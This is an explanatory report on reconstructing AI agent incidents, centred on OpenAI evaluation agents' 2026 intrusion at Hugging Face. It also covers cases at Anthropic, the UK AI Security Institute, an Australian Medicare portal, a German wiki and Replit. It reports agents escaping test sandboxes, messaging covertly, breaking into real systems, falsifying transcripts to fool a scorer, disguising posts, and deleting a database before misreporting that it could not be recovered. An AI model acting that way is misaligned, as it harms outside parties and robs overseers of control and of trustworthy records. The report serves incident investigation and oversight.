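The AgentRx system writes checks based on the tools' descriptions, any written rules and the run so far, then applies them step by step and lists each violation with the evidence. In one example, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, and a check recounted them from the tool's result. A second model reads the list and chooses the responsible step. On retail tasks, this raised accuracy in identifying that step from 29.9 percent for a model reading the transcript alone to 42.7 percent. On the short runs where AgentRx scored 82.5 percent, the model alone scored 80.2 percent. A cheaper version of the method cost 18 cents a run, compared with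 5 cents for the model alone.

The errors follow patterns that investigators can look for. AgentRx sometimes mistook a symptom for the cause. In one run, an agent wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded and planned everything that followed around the file. AgentRx instead identified the cause as a safety block at step 51, which was real but came much later. Confident closing statements also mislead models, as Advani found with customer-service agents. A model can also miss evidence because the software never passed it on. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, cut each step to 1,500 characters before the models read it.

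Investigators can sensibly use an ordinary program to list every refusal, approval and payment, since it can do this exactly, and a model to find passages that a person should read. The model should give the line number for each claim. A person who checks that line will quickly notice a false claim, but the check won't reveal passages that the model missed.

Investigators can estimate how much the model overlooks by reading a random sample of the passages it set aside. If 300 of these contain nothing relevant, the true share of relevant ones is probably below 1 percent. In a log of 100,000 passages, almost 1,000 relevant ones could still go unread.

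### Chain of thought as evidence of motive

The accountant may want to know whether the agent requested a goodwill payment to get around the refusal. Even if the transcript includes a chain of thought that appears to answer this, the written reasoning may leave out what actually influenced the model, as the research on hints showed.

SC Media notes that most commercial systems don't reveal the model's internal reasoning. It advises investigators to reconstruct what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. If a system provides a summary of the reasoning, the guide treats it as a useful supplement but not as authoritative evidence of intent. The guide later recommends logging why an agent made each decision, which is hard to reconcile with this advice.

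The chain of thought is most useful as a source of testable predictions. Suppose it contains the sentence "The refund failed, so a goodwill payment might work." If that was the real reason, the agent should request goodwill payments less often when investigators restore the conversation and remove the refusal of the refund. If it requests them just as often, the sentence probably wasn't the whole explanation. Investigators can run the same experiment when the chain of thought is missing or doesn't mention the refusal.

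Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe other changes investigators could make to the history, such as correcting an error, replacing a passage with neutral text of the same length, or presenting the same words as coming from a different source. In experiments they cite, changing only whether a wrong claim was presented as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, tool or memory changed the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. Investigators therefore need to preserve both the words of each message and the label that shows who or what supplied it.

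These tests show that the model has a tendency under certain conditions, but they don't prove what caused a specific call. A court that needs proof of intention would have to look at the people who built, instructed and supervised the agent.

### What can investigators recover without logs?

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for example when someone has pasted it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which marks text as agents write it so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote each part.

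1. Each agent receives its own secret key, and an auditor keeps a registry of the keys.
2. While an agent writes, its software uses the key to make some words slightly more likely and others slightly less. A reader doesn't notice the difference.
3. The auditor moves a window along the finished text and computes how well the words in it match each key.
4. Where the best match changes from one key to another, the auditor marks a boundary between two agents.

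With four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8 to 86.7 percent of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, to the right agent. The marks did not clearly change the models' accuracy on two sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems.

In a separate test on transcripts of failed runs, the researchers removed all the agents' names. Methods that relied on the marks then identified the agent responsible for the failure in 21.5 to 24.5 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent without marks. These figures are much lower than those for authorship because it is easier to identify who wrote a passage than whose mistake caused the failure. Even with the names in place, the same methods identified the responsible agent in only 33 to 54 percent of cases.

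The method works only if every company has its agents mark their text and registers their keys beforehand. Heavy rewriting removes the marks, and the researchers didn't test the method against deliberate attempts to remove or forge them.

It also recovers only authorship and the order of the passages. If the shop lost every log, the marks could show that its support agent wrote "your refund has gone through", but not which tools the agent called or whether the payment followed the shop's rules.

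## How was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face reconstructed?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, reached the internet, and found login credentials that other people had left exposed there. From 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data and source code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

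Three investigations of the intrusion have been published, each based on different records. Hugging Face released a technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day as OpenAI's report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the findings of a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

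### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The main source was logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, an online environment for running programs. The agents had taken over the sandbox, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face matched these logs, which show what an agent sent, with its own platform's logs, which show what arrived.

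Hugging Face decoded the recovered material with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Hosted models, which run on their providers' computers, had refused the work. Records of an attack consist largely of attack commands, and a provider's safety filters can't easily tell an investigator who submits them from an attacker who wants help. METR had a similar problem with OpenAI's filters, and called it crucial that OpenAI let it use a model without them. An investigator without such an arrangement needs a model they can run themselves. Using one also avoids sending stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

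Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging roughly three actions each. Grouping makes a long log easier to read, but someone has to judge which actions belong together. *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, describes how Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the whole log to rebuild the timeline and separate real effects from decoy activity. It also argues that Hugging Face detected the intrusion by connecting several anomalies that individually looked like noise.

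The table sets the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* beside events from the other two investigations.

| Date | Actions Hugging Face recovered | Events in OpenAI's or METR's account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents first run code on the outside sandbox, at 08:30 UTC |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials, at 09:41 |
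| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents first run code on Hugging Face's servers, at 16:07; their message traffic peaks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Many agents stop at about 01:30; others copy private data |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |

The actions that Hugging Face recovered and the messages that OpenAI kept both peak on 11 July, which makes each record more credible. But the two records don't match exactly. Hugging Face's first recovered action came six hours before agents first ran code on the sandbox, according to OpenAI's account. The early actions may have been attempts to get in, since OpenAI's table of events has agents sharing details of the sandbox at 03:32 that morning.

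The figure of 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes a similar point about the company's reassurances, noting that data may have left even if the reviewed logs show no bulk copying. Hugging Face's statement of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is similarly limited in reporting no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

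Hugging Face also lacked the agents' reasoning and most of their messages. Its timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". But METR later counted about 700 agents in the attack. A log of commands from a shared sandbox may not show whether they came from one agent or hundreds.

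### Warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI had much fuller records, some of which had already concerned staff. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package store to leave messages for each other. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

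The package store failed under heavy use on 4 July. The next day, staff investigating an alert found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, built a replacement and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why the communication mattered. The staff who handled the June alert, however, had already identified the board.

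OpenAI began responding after an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The alert was about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and none of OpenAI's alerts concerned the attack on Hugging Face itself. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check OpenAI's report. If the claim about monitoring is right, the evidence needed to prevent the attack was in the agents' reasoning at the time, and no monitoring system was checking it.

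### How the two companies discovered that they had the same case

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It was another three days before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found that its agents had been storing files in an account on the service of another company, which its report calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package store. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, singles out the moment when OpenAI asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that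 they already had been.

Together, these matches left little doubt, but some were stronger evidence than others. The credentials of Hugging Face's users had been exposed on the internet, and the login for the Organization 1 account had also leaked, so two unrelated attackers could have found the same ones. The hostname was stronger evidence because it belonged to a package store that OpenAI ran for its own research.

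All three were accidental. No identifier followed an agent from its evaluation to Hugging Face's servers. The requests arrived under the names of users whose credentials had leaked, and later under Hugging Face's own internal credentials, so Hugging Face's logs could record whose permission each request used, but not who was using it. Shared trace identifiers would have been of limited use, because the caller has to pass them on. OpenAI could have added an identifier to traffic leaving its network, but the agents sent many requests through the sandbox at Modal.

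Shared credentials caused the same problem inside OpenAI. By design, many research agents used one login for the package store. OpenAI stopped giving this login to new research agents after the July outage. But names on the new message board were also unreliable, because anyone who could post there could use any name.

The agents ran into this problem themselves. On 13 July, one of them mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages. METR counted 19 agents that published a key and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A signature could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but only an agent's own claim tied the key to that agent. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

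### What METR and Redwood Research read

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board and a set of agents' transcripts that included their chains of thought. The copy of the message board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and the team reassembled these entries into more than 70,000 messages and files.

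The team tested how complete the set of transcripts was by picking messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. The set grew as they did this.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Test of completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | None yet; the team said it could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | Found the author of 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
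| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | Found a likely author for 99 of 100 messages |

OpenAI had selected 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It repeated the August test on about 300 messages and estimated that these transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. For the last visit, it used a simpler rule and included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. This worked better because it didn't depend on anyone knowing in advance what the attack looked like.

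Every message on the board must have had an author, so the team could use the messages as a separate list to check the transcripts against. The check found one miss in 100, so the true share of missing authors could still be as high as about 5 percent. The test also can't detect agents that never used the board, because the search would not have selected their transcripts and they left no messages to trace.

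Even the transcripts OpenAI supplied had gaps. Some stopped early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's computing environment reset. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent that later saw them on the board but had no record of writing them, because the reset had erased that part of its history. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

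### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct these within the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for places where an agent had learned the time, for example from a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between:

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

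Here n is the position of an entry in the transcript, and t₁ and t₂ are the known times at positions n₁ and n₂. If entry 200 was recorded at 14:00 and entry 220 at 14:10, the formula puts entry 205 at 14:02:30. It assumes that every step takes equally long, so one slow operation can make the estimate inaccurate.

METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test favours the method, because known times tend to occur close together and estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

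The results agree with OpenAI's table of events. METR places the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI places it at 09:41. The agreement is only partly independent confirmation, because METR took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines. The estimates are accurate enough to order the main events, but not to show which of two agents acted first when they acted seconds apart.

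### Using a model to investigate its own kind

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The work cost about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or considering whether to warn a human, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR's figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these searches.

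METR found that the analysis agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description to a private Hugging Face repository, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

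GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no specific lie but says it can't rule out that the model misled it on purpose. METR could have reduced this risk by giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model, though that would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor or running an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises.

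METR checked what it could by hand but acknowledges that it often had to rely on the agents' conclusions. Many separate transcripts and messages support its broad findings, so these are more reliable than its accounts of individual events or its exact percentages.

### The falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contain passages that misreport the command that ran or the result it returned. In one, a command that should have produced the word "REAL" is followed by the result "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small experiments, easy to spot once someone looked.

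The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. They believed it would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended, but OpenAI was not running such a check. METR found little reasoning by the agents about hiding from people. Investigators still can't fully trust the transcripts, even though nobody edited them afterwards.

The count is a minimum. METR's first search for deception missed all the falsified passages, and its later search missed at least one agent that METR already knew had falsified part of its transcript. METR looked for subtler or larger falsification and found none, but a successful attempt might not be visible in the transcript.

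OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This seems to contradict METR, though that depends on which logs OpenAI means.

- Agents could reach some log files inside their own working environments, and they often edited them. METR says these edits had no effect on the transcripts it read, so here the two reports agree.
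- The transcripts that METR read do contain false passages. METR guesses that if OpenAI had used a model to check how agents solved their tasks, the model would have read transcripts like these. If so, the two statements conflict.
- OpenAI doesn't identify the logs that its graders and monitors see. They could be a separate record that the agents never reached.

OpenAI's wording allows other explanations too. It covers only attempts that OpenAI observed, and METR discovered the falsified passages on its last visit, ten days before both reports appeared. OpenAI may also mean that its logs accurately stored what the tools returned, even when it was false. So the two reports don't establish whether they describe the same records. Until OpenAI names the logs, an auditor should accept METR's finding for the transcripts and treat OpenAI's assurance about the other logs as unconfirmed.

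Signing the transcripts would not have exposed these passages, because the false content was there when the system first wrote them.

A smaller doubt is whether agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator access to the package store. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thinks it unlikely that they changed much. However, it had no transcripts from 19 July to check this.

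### Where the accounts differ

The most important disagreement is about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the answers to their test, and OpenAI said much the same in its report. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. Its analysis agents labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 were labelled with both motives. They labelled the scorer as the main interest for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent, but METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. Even so, METR's conclusion has better support than Hugging Face's, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution,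 and because METR could read the agents' chains of thought, which can reveal a motive that a command to download a private dataset doesn't.

The reports also differ on smaller points. OpenAI says an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while METR says two. Hugging Face had replaced two by the time OpenAI called, but neither report says whether these were the two METR counted. The agent mentioned "multiple accounts" in its reasoning, which fits either number.

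The figures for impossible tasks are harder to reconcile. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. If both figures are right, models have given correct answers to some tasks that can't be solved as intended, perhaps by cheating. OpenAI's setup didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so scores alone couldn't show whether it had cheated.

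At around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process ended them, but does not know what it was. OpenAI's report doesn't mention the stoppage, although OpenAI ran the computers.

### Was the outside review independent enough?

OpenAI set the limits of an investigation into its own incident. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it handled the earlier warnings, or how its training had produced the behaviour. The dates excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. For June, METR saw one transcript and no messages, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. As a result, the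 public has only OpenAI's account of why nobody connected the warnings.

METR's access was also limited. It could ask OpenAI for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had shut down the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, so METR couldn't test an explanation by changing part of an agent's history and running the agent again. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from chains of thought, while METR's private version had more than 100, so readers have to trust METR's paraphrases of the rest.

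METR answers that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from omissions marked in the report. It took no payment beyond the free credits, and says that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave it more data on request. It also admits a conflict, because it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This influenced some of its decisions during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

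That is a reasonable defence of the report's account of the agents. The wider access clearly mattered, since METR learned about the falsified transcripts only on its third visit and would have missed them if the review had ended after the planned two days. But this also shows how much the findings depended on OpenAI's decision to invite the team back, and METR's defence can't make up for the questions that the agreement excluded.

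### What each investigation could establish

| Investigation | Records it held | What it lacked | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 recovered actions, logs from the outside sandbox, its own platform's logs | Chains of thought, most of the agents' messages, at first the identity of the model | What the agents did to its systems and when, as far as the logs survived |
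| OpenAI | Transcripts, chains of thought, the message board, security alerts, files from the Organization 1 account | A reliable link between each agent and its network activity; Hugging Face's findings until 20 July | That its agents were responsible, how they reached Hugging Face, and which warnings came earlier |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, interviews with OpenAI researchers | Exact times, direct access to OpenAI's systems, the main model, most records from before 7 July and after 13 July | How the agents cooperated, what reasons they gave, and that some transcripts contain false passages |

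## What did other incidents leave on record?

In five other incidents, the time between an agent's action and its discovery ranged from less than a day to about three months. The longest known delays occurred at companies that had records of what the agent did but had not searched them.

OpenAI found that one of its agents had opened non-public files on an Australian government website for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Anthropic found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, targeted real people. Outside researchers found thousands of posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki. In the fifth case, an ordinary business one from 2025, a coding agent sold by Replit deleted a customer's database.

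| Case | When the agent acted | When someone noticed | Delay in days | What revealed it | What remains publicly unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August, at OpenAI | Up to 54 | A search of old training and test runs | Exactly how the agent got in |
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | 85 to 114 for the earliest | A search of old transcripts | The exact dates |
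| AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July | 0 to 3 | Network monitoring | Whether the agent knew its targets were real |
| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before September, by some OpenAI staff | Unknown | For the public, the wiki's edit history | When OpenAI first knew |
| Replit | July 2025 | Within about a day | 0 or 1 | The customer noticed missing data | Why the agent deleted the data |

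### The Medicare portal

OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and then accessed non-public material, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct the timeline. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the event.

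The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI's account also changed. In the email, it said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have found more in the meantime or used the word "credentials" differently. Someone at Services Australia who relied on the email could have concluded that no passwords needed changing.

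People outside the two organisations can't check either version. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that neither side had released the agent's activity logs. The prime minister said the agent found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. But archived copies of the website suggested the portal's own code directed visitors to an address that needed no login, so the agent may not have needed to get around anything.

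The open address may explain how the agent reached the service, but not everything it did there. OpenAI says the model also ran commands and wrote files. Comparing the portal's server log with the agent's transcript could show whether the portal refused any requests and what the agent did next.

OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian agencies. At one of them, Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, because that depends on the department's own access policies. An investigator would need those policies as well as the list of queries to settle the question.

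### Anthropic's search of old tests

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

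The models' task in the tests was to break into fictional companies. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Neither company noticed until the review. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped.

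Anthropic identified all three incidents by the second day of the review. Evidence of the earliest, which dated from April, had existed for about three months by then.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had not detected anything themselves. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The public registry's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, long before Anthropic knew that its model was responsible.

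The transcripts also contain the models' reasoning. In all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system was real, yet none of the runs stopped for that reason. Mythos 5, a newer model, considered that it might be on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. Such passages are good evidence that the possibility came up in the run, but weaker evidence of why the model continued.

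### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs with software and by hand. They found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread across 10 runs.

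Infosecurity Magazine contrasts this one-hour response with the delay in Australia to show the value of good evidence. The comparison slightly favors AISI, because the hour is counted from the alert and the agents had been acting since 25 July. AISI says that general network monitoring caught the traffic after the fact and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access, so an outside connection was not suspicious in itself.

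One agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless after someone challenged its code. This made the visible web page a poor record, so investigators needed the transcript or the platform's edit history. AISI later worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. The removal protects other users, but outsiders now depend on the copies that AISI and GitHub kept.

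AISI has not established when the agent understood that it was acting on real people, and describes the evidence as mixed. Willison quotes a similar passage from AISI's technical report, which calls the extent of the model's awareness uncertain.

### The German wiki

The wiki case became public through a record that OpenAI didn't control. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by agents on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

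A count of edits would have revealed the activity, but hardly anyone used the site and no one was watching it. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the activity for weeks, and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. An edit history can show what was posted and when, but outsiders need OpenAI's records to learn what task the agents had and who at OpenAI knew about the activity.

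### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told it to make no further changes, but according to his posts at the time, it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

Lemkin noticed that data was missing and asked the agent, which admitted deleting it. The agent also told him that he could not restore the database from an earlier version, but he tried and it worked.

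The agent correctly admitted that it had deleted the data but wrongly said that the data could not be recovered. It made both statements in the same conversation and sounded equally certain each time. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the empty database, but he could test the claim about recovery only by trying to restore the data. A customer who believed that claim might have rebuilt the data by hand or overwritten the version needed to restore it.

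The agent also wrote that it had panicked, a claim nobody can check against a database. Most of the public evidence is Lemkin's screenshots, which show what the agent told him but not the full sequence of its tool calls.

### Why did old transcripts go unread?

OpenAI found the Medicare incident and Anthropic found its three because of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Without it, both companies might have taken much longer, so the length of these delays depends partly on luck. What one agent did in April was discovered only after a different company's agents caused trouble in July. AISI also began a wider search after its own alert, and is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour.

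This affects how long companies should keep transcripts. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the default for transcripts in Claude Code, the record of the Medicare incident would have expired on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents. Under the same limit, Anthropic's April transcripts would have been gone by the end of May.

The affected organisation has the same problem with its own logs. Services Australia first saw OpenAI's email 84 days after the agent entered the portal. An agency that kept its server logs for 60 days would already have deleted the ones it needed to check the developer's account of what happened.

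A late search also finds only what the searchers know to look for. Anthropic, for example, looked for models that had reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion missed most of the activity, so its wider review could miss incidents too. That review covered the period back to November 2025 and was still under way in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

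Live monitoring shortened the delay at AISI, but one case can't show how well it works in general. The network monitor caught one agent's unusual traffic. Staff discovered the other actions, including two by a different company's model, only when they read the transcripts. A company needs live monitoring to alert staff, and transcripts so they can find out what happened.

### Who had to be told?

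People besides the owners of the systems the agents had entered also needed to know. Anthropic told Irregular, the affected organisations and the registry that had hosted the malicious package. AISI told GitHub, which helped notify the users the agent had contacted.

Anthropic sent its first notices three days after identifying the incidents, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company now notifies affected parties immediately, because "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

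He is right, but an early notice will sometimes be wrong, as OpenAI's email about credentials may have been. The sender should therefore say which records it has searched so far and correct the notice when it finds more.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. Australia has since said it will introduce one, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

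### How typical are these cases?

Published incidents are a selected sample. Someone had to notice the action, connect it to an agent, and choose to publish it or fail to keep it private. Incidents that nobody has discovered can't appear in the table, so the typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest. Serious incidents are also more likely to become news than minor ones, so the sample is a poor guide to how much harm agents usually cause.

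The sample is also biased towards the developers of advanced models and the organisations that test them. The four cases from 2026 all involved such organisations, and in at least three the models ran without the usual public safeguards. A business that loses data to its own agent has less reason to tell anyone. The Replit case is well known because the customer made it public himself.

Even where an organisation gives the number of runs, the rates can't be generalised. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 percent, which is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500. But AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its runs were also not independent, because some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. And AISI counted attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs that ended in access to someone's systems.

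### METR's count and its proposal

METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, has made the broadest count of incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documents 44, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These include escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information.

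The number shows that such behaviour is not confined to one company or one accident. It can't be used to calculate how often the behaviour occurs, because it doesn't include the tasks that agents completed without trouble, and a company that monitors its agents closely will have more incidents to report.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. Investigators would first establish what the agent did, whether it tried to deceive anyone, and which safeguards were in place. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the company's planned remedy would address it.

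METR wants investigators to have much more than a log: complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search the training data for similar incidents. Some questions might require retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

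OpenAI gave METR transcripts and interviews after the Hugging Face intrusion, but the agreed questions excluded the models' training. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that he was troubled by reports that it had restricted independent auditing. OpenAI has promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The framework would address METR's request for systematic records if it covers incidents that cause no visible harm.

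AISI also plans to have METR review its incident, but the two were still settling the scope when AISI published its account. Anthropic has discussed a review in which METR would receive every transcript and could run the relevant models. That would let METR test its explanations on the models, which it could not do with the main model at OpenAI.
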